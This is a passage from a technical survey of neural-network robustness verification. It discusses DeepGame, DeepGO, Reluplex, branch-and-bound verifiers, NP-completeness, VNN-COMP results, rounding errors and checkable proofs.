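The game can be changed so that Player I tries to make the distance long while Player II still tries to make it short. Wu and colleagues call the value of this game feature robustness. In a simplified version, Player I chooses one feature and Player II has to change the class by altering only that feature. In their picture of a cat on grass, changing two pixels is enough to change the class if they can be in different features, so the maximum safe radius is 2 in changed pixels. If the changes have to stay within one feature, the sky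 and the cat each take three pixels, the trees four and the grass five. Feature robustness is the largest of these numbers, 5. An attacker who can change only four pixels will fail if restricted to the grass, but five pixels are enough in any of the features.

DeepGame again computes the upper bounds with Monte Carlo tree search. For the lower bounds it uses alpha-beta pruning, a classic method for two-player games. Suppose Player I has found a feature that withstands changes of up to 0.5, and Player II then finds that a change of 0.3 to a second feature alters the class. Player I will not choose the second feature, so DeepGame does not need to search the rest of it.

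On a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten features, the bounds after three iterations were 0.48 and 1.75, much closer together than for the MNIST digit. For a traffic sign with a speed limit of 70, Player I won by finding at least one feature where no change within the allowed distance could alter the answer, although changing a single pixel was enough to alter it in five of the others. This helps show which parts of a picture a decision depends on. As a safety guarantee, it is weaker than the maximum safe radius because a real attacker need not restrict changes to one feature.

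### When the theorem applies

Theorem 1 has a condition that must hold at every grid point in the region. It is far more restrictive than it looks.

With 784 pixels and L2, half of d(2, τ) is 14τ. A grid point's ball of radius 14τ therefore contains its neighbours, which are only τ away, and every grid point that differs from it by one step in up to 196 pixels. The proof requires each grid point to be what the paper's Definition 9 calls a misclassification aggregator. This means that if any input in the grid point's ball has a different class from x, the grid point must too. Suppose that one grid point in the region is adversarial. It lies in its neighbours' balls, so they must be adversarial as well. The same applies to their neighbours, and so on back to x, which cannot have a different class from itself. The condition can therefore hold only in a region where no grid point is adversarial.

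A finer grid does not get around this. The margin is zero at a boundary between two classes, and some grid point always lies within half of d(k, τ) of the boundary. The Lipschitz constants limit that point's margin to at most H times half of d(k, τ), and the condition requires at least that amount, so both can hold only if the margin equals it exactly. Under L-infinity, the balls are boxes that touch without containing each other's centres, so the class can in principle change, but only if the boundary runs exactly along the faces of the boxes.

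Theorem 1 is still true, but apart from such coincidences it applies only where there is no adversarial example to measure the distance to. It can, however, prove that a ball is safe. For any ball smaller than the maximum safe radius, a fine enough grid will satisfy the condition. As the ball grows towards that radius, the smallest margin in it approaches zero and the grid has to become finer without limit. For a fixed grid spacing, the theorem therefore does not support Wu and colleagues' claim that DeepGame is theoretically guaranteed to reach the exact value.

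### DeepGO and the sawtooth

In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) used Lipschitz constants without a fixed grid. Their tool, DeepGO, calculates the lowest and highest values that a network's output can take when some pixels vary within given limits. If the network's confidence in the right class stays above its confidence in every other class, the region is safe. Repeating the calculation for larger and smaller regions would narrow down the maximum safe radius.

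For example, let one pixel vary from 0 to 1, let w be the network's confidence in the right class, and suppose that 2 is a Lipschitz constant for w, so w changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. DeepGO runs the network at both ends and gets 0.9 each time. The graph of w must then lie on or above two lines, one falling from the left end with slope −2 and one rising to the right end with slope 2. The lines meet in the middle at −0.1, which is a useless lower bound.

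DeepGO now runs the network at the meeting point, 0.5, and gets a confidence of 0.7. Drawing lines from this point as well produces a sawtooth with two lowest points, at pixel values of 0.3 and 0.7, where the confidence bound is 0.3. The lowest possible confidence is therefore at least 0.3, and it is at most 0.7 because the network produced that value. DeepGO keeps sampling at the lowest point of the sawtooth until the two bounds differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

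For several pixels, it nests these searches. To evaluate one value of the first pixel, it finds the minimum over the second, and each value of the second requires a search over the third. If one search took ten runs of the network, two pixels would take 100 runs and eight would take 100 million. DeepGO reduces the number of runs by working on the most promising sub-searches first, whatever their level. The errors of the nested searches add rather than multiply, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

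### Estimating the constant from samples

The sawtooth proves a bound only if the Lipschitz constant is large enough, but a larger constant makes the teeth deeper and the search slower. DeepGO can therefore estimate the constant during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor η greater than 1.

In the example, the steepest slope after three samples is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With η = 1.5, the estimated constant is 0.6 instead of 2. The teeth then reach down only to 0.65, which is 0.05 below the lowest sample. With a tolerance of 0.05, the value the researchers used on MNIST, DeepGO would stop and report that the lowest confidence lies between 0.65 and 0.70. But a function with a true constant of 2 could fall from 0.9 at the first sample to 0.3 and rise back to 0.7 by the second. No sample fell in the dip, so the data would show no sign of it.

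Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate does not harm convergence, because it exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many samples. A real search stops after finitely many, so the guarantee holds at best in the limit, and only if the samples fill the whole interval. The search puts new samples where the sawtooth is lowest, and if the estimated constant is too small, the search may never return to the part of the interval with the dip.

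A later experiment confirms that this can go wrong. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues at Exeter and Liverpool built DeepAgn (*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, 2023), which extends DeepGO to recurrent networks, which process sequences. It uses the same rule for estimating the constant. When they set the constant to 0.1, DeepAgn gave an incorrect safe radius. With constants of 1 or more, it gave the correct radius but needed more iterations as the constant grew.

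### Speed, and eight pixels

DeepGO needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant, so its running time depends on the number of inputs that vary and hardly at all on the number of neurons. Ruan and colleagues compared it with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, two verifiers that analyse every ReLU unit. SHERLOCK uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

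| Network | Hidden layers and neurons, as listed | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-0 | 1 layer, 100 neurons | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| N-1 | 1 layer, 200 neurons | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| N-2 | 1 layer, 500 neurons | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| N-3 | 1 layer, 500 neurons | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| N-4 | 1 layer, 1,000 neurons | 7 min 57.8 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
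| N-5 | 6 layers, 250 neurons | 9 min 48.4 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, 36 times faster than SHERLOCK. It ran on a notebook, while the other times come from the SHERLOCK paper, which used a workstation with 23 cores. The comparison is less direct than the table suggests. The tools may have solved different problems, because the Oxford and Liverpool team trained six networks of its own on the SHERLOCK paper's data. All the networks had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for DeepGO, whose running time grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The table does support the narrower claim that adding neurons barely slows DeepGO down.

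The experiments on images used MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and seven networks with 5 to 19 layers. The researchers marked out four groups of eight pixels by hand and let each pixel in a group take any value from black to white. One network recognised a 0 with 99.95% confidence, and DeepGO found that changing the eight pixels in one group could move this confidence only between 74.36% and 99.98%. Since the confidences of all classes sum to 100%, no other class could get more than 25.64%, so no change to those pixels could alter the network's answer. For a 9 and another group of pixels, the range was 94.2% to 100% for one network and 1.8% to 100% for another, which misclassified some of the altered pictures as an 8.

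Within these regions, eight pixels may change completely, which is far more than a small norm ball allows, but the other 188 may not change at all. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a slight darkening of the whole picture. DeepAgn's audio experiment in 2023 had the same limitation. Each one-second clip consisted of 8,000 values, and Zhang and colleagues reported an exact maximum safe radius of 0.1591 for changes to just seven of them.

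### Counting changed pixels

The theorems behind DeepGame do not cover L0, the number of changed pixels. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) wrote a separate tool for it, DeepTRE, which is called L0-TRE in their paper *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. It tries changes to every single pixel, then every pair, then every triple. For each set of pixels, it runs the network on a grid of possible values and records the largest fall in confidence in the original class. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, so DeepTRE runs many of these tests in parallel on a graphics processor.

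If no change to t pixels alters the class, the lower bound becomes t. For the upper bound, DeepTRE applies the most damaging changes one after another until the class changes, then undoes the unnecessary ones.

As the paper describes it, DeepTRE checks the class only for the one change to each picture that most reduces confidence in the original class. This is enough to establish the lower bound when there are two classes, but may not be when there are more. Suppose one change leaves the original class at 40% and two rivals at 30% each, while another leaves the original class at 45% and a single rival at 55%. Only the second alters the answer, but DeepTRE would check the first and call the picture safe. The grid also needs a margin large enough to cover the values between its points, as in DeepGame.

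The average safe radius for 5,300 of the reduced MNIST digits was 2.1 pixels. The first round, which took less than a tenth of a second per picture, had already given an estimate of 1.97. Ruan and colleagues call the average safe radius "global robustness", but it describes a sample of test pictures and gives no guarantee for a new one. On CIFAR-10, where they stopped after the first round, changing an average of 2.62 pixels was enough to alter the network's answer. Like the Nexar result, this is evidence of fragility that does not depend on the proofs.

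### Video

The game also works on videos if the players change the motion instead of the pixels. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) describes motion by its optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each point appears to move between frames. Player I picks the flow between two frames, and Player II changes it at one point. The classifier combined VGG16, which processed one frame per second, with a recurrent network to recognise actions in UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short clips. It recognised a long jump with 100% confidence, but after barely visible changes to the flow, it classified the same clip as floor gymnastics with 86.1% confidence.

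For a clip of a hammer throw, the lower bound on the safe radius reached 52.95 after 1,000 iterations, while the upper bound was 5,670.31, about 107 times as large. For a gymnastics clip, the bounds were 146.61 and 2,100.45, which differ by a factor of about 14. Calculating the gradients for the upper bound took about 30 minutes per frame.

Wu and Kwiatkowska call changes below the lower bound "absolutely safe". This claim depends on the same kind of grid condition as in DeepGame, but a further step is missing here. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores change when the video changes by a given distance, whereas the grid spacing is a distance between flows. The relation between the two distances depends on the algorithm that extracts the flow, and the paper does not establish it. Without it, one cannot tell whether the grid is fine enough.

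### Lipschitz bounds up to 2026

All of these methods need a good Lipschitz constant, which is hard to get. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers easily gives a valid one, and for a ReLU layer that constant is the norm of its weight matrix. But the product assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change by nearly that much. *LEVIS (2024)* compares safe radii from the product of norms with those from exact optimisation, on a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid. Under L1, the product gave 4.80 and exact optimisation gave 47.28. The radii were 4.52 and 16.24 under L-infinity, and 12.88 and 28.12 under L2.

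The smallest valid Lipschitz constant would give the best bounds, but calculating it exactly is NP-hard, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*. The team, which includes Ruan and Huang, therefore used DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that does not need the constant. This makes it easier to apply, but without a limit on the slope, no finite number of samples can exclude a narrow dip.

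This kind of search suits the geometric transformations they chose much better than changes to individual pixels. A transformation such as a rotation alters the whole picture but has only a few parameters, so the search has only a few dimensions. Others have continued in this direction. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation (2024)* combines Lipschitz optimisation with linear bounds. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies (2026)*, which cites DeepGO, applies Lipschitz optimisation to homographies, the distortions of a flat surface seen from different viewpoints.

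A larger body of research avoids the difficulty by building networks whose Lipschitz constant is small and known from the start. The margin then gives a simple certificate, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)* sets out for general distances. If the whole list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under L2, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the distance moved, so a margin of 0.5 guarantees a safe radius of about 0.35. This method needs no grid or game. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, that the certificate takes no more computation than running the network once.

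The network must be designed and trained for this purpose, so the method cannot certify an ordinary network that already exists. These networks were also long limited in size and in accuracy on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. They also raised, by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models, the share of ImageNet pictures that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at an L2 distance of 1. That distance is still small for a photograph. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by about 0.0026, less than one step in an 8-bit image.

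## Complete verification, its cost and whether its answers can be trusted

Lipschitz methods need only a limit on how steeply a network's output can change, whereas complete verifiers use the network's individual ReLU units. If every unit stays on or stays off throughout a region, the network is linear there, and finding its lowest output is a routine calculation. A program could go through all the on-off patterns and solve one linear problem for each. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 patterns, a number with 91 digits, so a verifier is useful only if it can rule out most of them in large groups.

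### Reluplex

Reluplex, built at Stanford, takes its name from ReLU and simplex, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It searches the region for a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

Reluplex represents each ReLU unit with two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect the variables of neighbouring layers. Reluplex gives every variable a starting value and then repairs the violated constraints one at a time. During the repairs, a unit's output variable may temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input variable.

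*Reluplex* illustrates this with a network that has one input x and two hidden units. The units receive x and −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. Can the output lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1? All values start at 0, so the output is too small, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum right, the first unit must now pass on 0.5, although it receives 0. Reluplex repairs this by raising the received value to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 as well. The second unit then receives −0.5 and passes on 0, as it should. Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. (The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input. By the printed equations it is |x|, which makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1.)

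Such repairs can repeat without settling the problem, so when Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables. If a unit's input can no longer be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

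Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The networks were a candidate to replace a table of more than 2 GB, and together they need less than 3 MB.

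Reluplex proved that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved, for 41 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and slow, but it ran out of time on four others. Those 41 proofs took more than four and a half days of computing and about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of 2^300.

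Reluplex found an input on which one network's advice differed from the table, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown. A different property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the property was at fault.

Proving local robustness took much longer as the region grew. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

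### Branch and bound

Researchers at Oxford showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) that Reluplex and several other complete verifiers are versions of one older method, branch and bound. The paper appeared at the conference NeurIPS in 2018. Bunel, Lu and colleagues extended it in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), which was published in a journal in 2020.

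They first put every question into the same form by adding a few layers that turn the network's scores into a single number, which is positive exactly when the property holds. For local robustness, this number can be the original class's score minus the highest rival score. The property holds on a region if the number's lowest value there is positive.

The verifier keeps a list of regions, starting with the original one. It takes a region from the list and calculates a lower bound on the output. If the bound is positive, the region contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. If not, the verifier runs the network on some inputs from the region. If one of them gives a negative output, it is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the verifier splits the region in two and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

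A split can halve the range of one input or fix one ReLU unit as on or off. Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the bound can be exact, so a verifier that splits on units eventually finishes.

Within this scheme, verifiers differ in how they choose a region, split it and calculate the bound. For example, suppose a ReLU unit receives an input between −1 and 1. Reluplex requires only that the output is at least 0, at least the input and at most 1. Planet, another verifier that Bunel and colleagues fit into the scheme, replaces the upper limit of 1 with a straight line that rises from 0 when the input is −1 to 1 when the input is 1. For an input of 0, Reluplex therefore allows outputs up to 1 and Planet only up to 0.5. Both allow outputs that the unit can never produce, but Planet allows fewer of them.

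### An example with one input

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). This is a network with two identical hidden units, and its output layer subtracts one unit's result from the other's. Clearly y is always 0, but a verifier has to prove it.

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network layer by layer. Each hidden unit produces a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their difference, y, between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. It doesn't account for the two units always producing the same value. Planet's straight line narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5.

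Splitting on the sign of x gives two cases. If x is between −1 and 0, both units produce 0, so y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic again gives −1 to 1, so this split alone does not solve the problem. Repeatedly halving the input range would tighten the bounds only slowly. With 100 equal pieces between 0 and 1, the bounds on y would be −0.01 and 0.01, and no finite number of pieces would bring them to exactly 0.

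A verifier can avoid this by keeping each unit's formula in x instead of only its lower and upper bounds. In the positive half, both units are on and each outputs x, so y = x − x = 0. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, uses this method, which is called symbolic interval propagation. In larger networks, the formulas become inexact wherever a unit could be either on or off, so the verifier still has to split the input range.

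### The Oxford experiments

Bunel and colleagues compared verification methods on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Their best method, BaBSB, solved 98.4% of them within one hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB solved as many as Reluplex in about a hundredth of the time. Part of the difference may come from the linear solvers, because Reluplex used a free one and the Oxford methods used Gurobi, a faster commercial one.

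Before each split, BaBSB quickly estimates how much splitting each input's range would improve the bound, and chooses the input with the largest estimated improvement. This produced about a tenth as many regions as always halving the longest range. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per region, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it examined far fewer regions.

ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, while networks for MNIST images have 784. On the MNIST networks, BaBSB did badly, and Reluplex and Planet solved none of the easier properties within 100 seconds. The researchers therefore developed BaBSR, which splits on ReLU units and can score all the candidates in a single backward pass. BaBSR did best on a network with 4,804 units. On a smaller version with 1,226 units, it was faster on the easier properties, but a general mixed-integer programming method did slightly better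 on the hardest ones. That method also did best on a set of small artificial networks with strongly correlated units, where BaBSR's scores were of little use.

Solving the linear problems was now the main obstacle, since each took several seconds on the larger MNIST network. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, divided the problem into small pieces, roughly one per layer. Neighbouring pieces share some values, and the method adds a weighted penalty when their copies of those values differ. Any set of weights gives a valid lower bound, and adjusting the weights improves it, so the program can stop at any time. The calculations resemble ordinary passes through the network and run well on graphics processors. The method produced bounds comparable to those of standard solvers in a fraction of the time.

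De Palma and others then extended the parallel computation to the search itself. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), the program handles 100 to 1,600 regions at once and calculates up to 45,000 bounds in parallel.

### NP-completeness

No known method is fast on every network, however good the bounds. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems that seem to need much longer, including 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with up to three variables that can be true or false. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true.

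To turn a formula into a network, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. In each clause, write q for the value of a variable, or for 1 minus that value if the clause negates it. Assuming that no variable occurs twice in the same clause, let the output be

y = Σ [x − ReLU(2x − 1)] + Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) − 1/2

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. A term in the first sum is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the second sum counts the false clauses.

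If an assignment makes the formula true, both sums are 0 and y is −1/2. If no assignment does, then rounding each value of any input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false. Before the rounding, that clause's term was at least 1 minus the distances its variables moved, and the first sum adds those distances back, so y is at least 1/2. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input makes y negative, which a complete verifier can decide.

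In the unsatisfiable formula "v and not v", the two clause terms always add up to 1, so y would never fall below 1/2 even without the first sum. Other formulas need that sum, such as the one made up of the eight clauses that together exclude every assignment of three variables. Setting all inputs to 0.5 makes each of its clause terms 0, so without the first sum the network's output would indicate a solution where none exists.

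The proof printed in *Reluplex* is flawed because every value between 0 and 1, including 0.5, satisfies a condition meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem NP-hard. The paper on DeepGO also contains a reduction from 3-SAT, but its equivalence is worded differently and fails for the formula that consists of the single variable v. The network above handles that formula correctly, with an output of −1/2 at v = 1.

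NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so a verifier can still be quick on a particular network. It also doesn't establish how slow the best possible method must be.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

For a long time, researchers answered that last question by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis holds, every complete verifier would need time exponential in the number of inputs on some networks, because the network above has one input per variable.

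The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation, found by an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported.

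The NP-completeness proof doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands, and it remains unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. Today's verifiers don't become faster either. The new algorithms solve logical formulas, so to use one on a network, a programmer would have to encode all the network's arithmetic bit by bit. The resulting formula would have far more variables than the network has ReLU units. An algorithm whose running time grows less than exponentially with the number of variables can therefore still be slower than trying every on-off pattern of the ReLU units.

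### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that started in 2020, measures how well verifiers perform in practice. Participants propose benchmarks, each a set of networks with properties to check and time limits, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

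*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools, 16 regular-track benchmarks and nine extended-track benchmarks. The regular-track results were as follows.

| Tool, 2025 | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
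| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The scores and the numbers of solved problems are those for the exact check. With the small tolerance, the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. This made more counterexamples valid, and so more "holds" answers wrong. SobolBox gave by far the most wrong answers of this kind. It samples the network's outputs and may answer "holds" when the samples show no violation, so its developer describes these answers as unsound.

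*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

| Tool, 2026 | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
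| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Agate's developer traced many of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Two people at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, by having Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code write it over two months.

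None of the tools comes from Oxford, Liverpool or Edinburgh, but research at these universities has clearly influenced the competition. The best tools in both years combined branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors, and the α,β-CROWN team cites the 2018 Oxford paper for the method. The Edinburgh group contributed safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, the common format for stating properties.

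The winner solved 94% of the regular problems in 2026, but a verifier won't necessarily succeed on 94% of the networks people want to verify. The proposers choose problems that current tools have some chance of solving within the time limits, and some are quite easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then calculates bounds without any splitting, solved 46% of the problems.

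Another 2026 benchmark shows that complete verification can still need too much computation to give an answer. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 pictures for each of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, and for one network the share was 14%.

### 138 million parameters and 70,000

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and which DLV also searched in 2017. The competition's vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. This difference matters to anyone who wants to apply these methods to today's language models, which are also built on transformers.

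The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the region, and on how well the verifier can bound the other operations. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which may leave most of the network's units fixed, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The 18 properties have a total time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each.

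A transformer also uses attention, which multiplies input-dependent quantities together and passes them through further curved functions. These operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, therefore reduced the models to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The properties allow each pixel value to change by 1/255, a single step in an 8-bit image.

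The team also removed pictures for which an attack succeeded or a simple bound was enough to prove robustness, so the benchmark contains mostly difficult cases. Even so, the sizes show that verifying a 138-million-parameter network for some regions does not mean one could verify a transformer of the same size.

### Rounding errors

A proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point numbers and round after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

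Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps it measured the accumulated error and, if that exceeded 0.000001, recalculated its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues wrote that this increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness".

At the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. The competition also accepted counterexamples that only almost violated a property, so one tool could receive credit for such a counterexample while another correctly proved the property. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001,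 the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot be used to show that another tool's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise because their reference run also rounds.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, raised the more basic objection that a verifier's bound on the exact output, even if correct, may not cover the rounded output that the deployed network computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this by accident, but the attack is a concern when the user does not trust the network's supplier.

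### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their errors are unrelated to rounding. Bunel and colleagues ran Reluplex on a set of artificial networks whose properties were all true by design, and it reported several properties as violated. A direct encoding in Gurobi also produced incorrect counterexamples on another set.

Errors of this kind are easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. An incorrect "holds" is much harder to detect. In the competition, it is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If none does, nobody loses points, so the tables may show too few wrong answers.

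Two benchmarks deal with this by using problems whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, which its proposer converted into networks with one hidden layer. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks have difficulty finding. In the 2025 version every property was false, so a verifier that answered "holds" probably had a bug. Both benchmarks can expose unsound verifiers, but a verifier that passes them may still be unsound.

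### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof with its answer, so that the user only has to trust the much smaller program that checks the proof. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On the ACAS Xu networks, proof production worked in almost all cases and took little extra time.

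The proofs rely on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them can always produce an obvious contradiction. For example, this can refute the claim that y can reach 0.1 in the earlier network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). If a and b are the outputs of the two hidden units, the equations where x is positive are a = x, b = x and y = a − b. Multiplying these by 1, −1 and 1 and adding them gives y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.1. Where x is negative, the first two equations become a = 0 and b = 0, and the same multipliers work.

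The proof is therefore a tree with one branch for each case and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the cases cover everything, then multiplies and adds. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof tree can be as large as the verifier's search, which for one ACAS Xu property involved more than a million splits.

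The checker for Marabou's proofs was itself a C++ program that could have bugs and rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, including Komendantskaya and Katz, therefore wrote a new one, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Imandra is a programming language and theorem prover that can calculate with exact numbers. The team used it to prove that if the checker accepts a proof, the constraints have no solution.

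This removes the need to trust Marabou's search or arithmetic, but users still have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network and property into constraints. The result also concerns the network in exact arithmetic, so the objection by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity about the rounded outputs of a deployed network still applies. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs for all "holds" answers, but as of 2026 a tool can still earn full points without providing them.

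## Guarantees stated as probabilities

When a complete verifier finds an adversarial example, it reports that local robustness fails, whether such examples fill half the region or a billionth of it. For many large networks, it gives no answer. From 2018 onwards, researchers at Oxford therefore also worked on probabilistic guarantees. With such guarantees, "99% robust" can mean several things.

Suppose an input x can be any number from 0 to 1, and the right answer is always "cat". A network answers "cat" if x is below a threshold t and "dog" otherwise. If t is 0.99, the network is right on a random input 99% of the time, but it is not robust, because 0.995 is an adversarial example. Now let the network be random too, with t equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. A network is robust on the whole region only if t is above 1, which is true of 50% of the networks. Yet a random network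 is right on a random input 97.5% of the time.

Estimating these figures by sampling adds another probability, the confidence that the sample was not misleading. High confidence doesn't mean the network is robust, since one can be 99% confident that a network fails on half its inputs.

### What sampling costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed. Each sample is a yes-or-no test, such as running the network on a random input and checking the class. If p is the true probability of success and p̂ is the share of successes in n independent samples, then

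P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ 2e^(−2nθ²)

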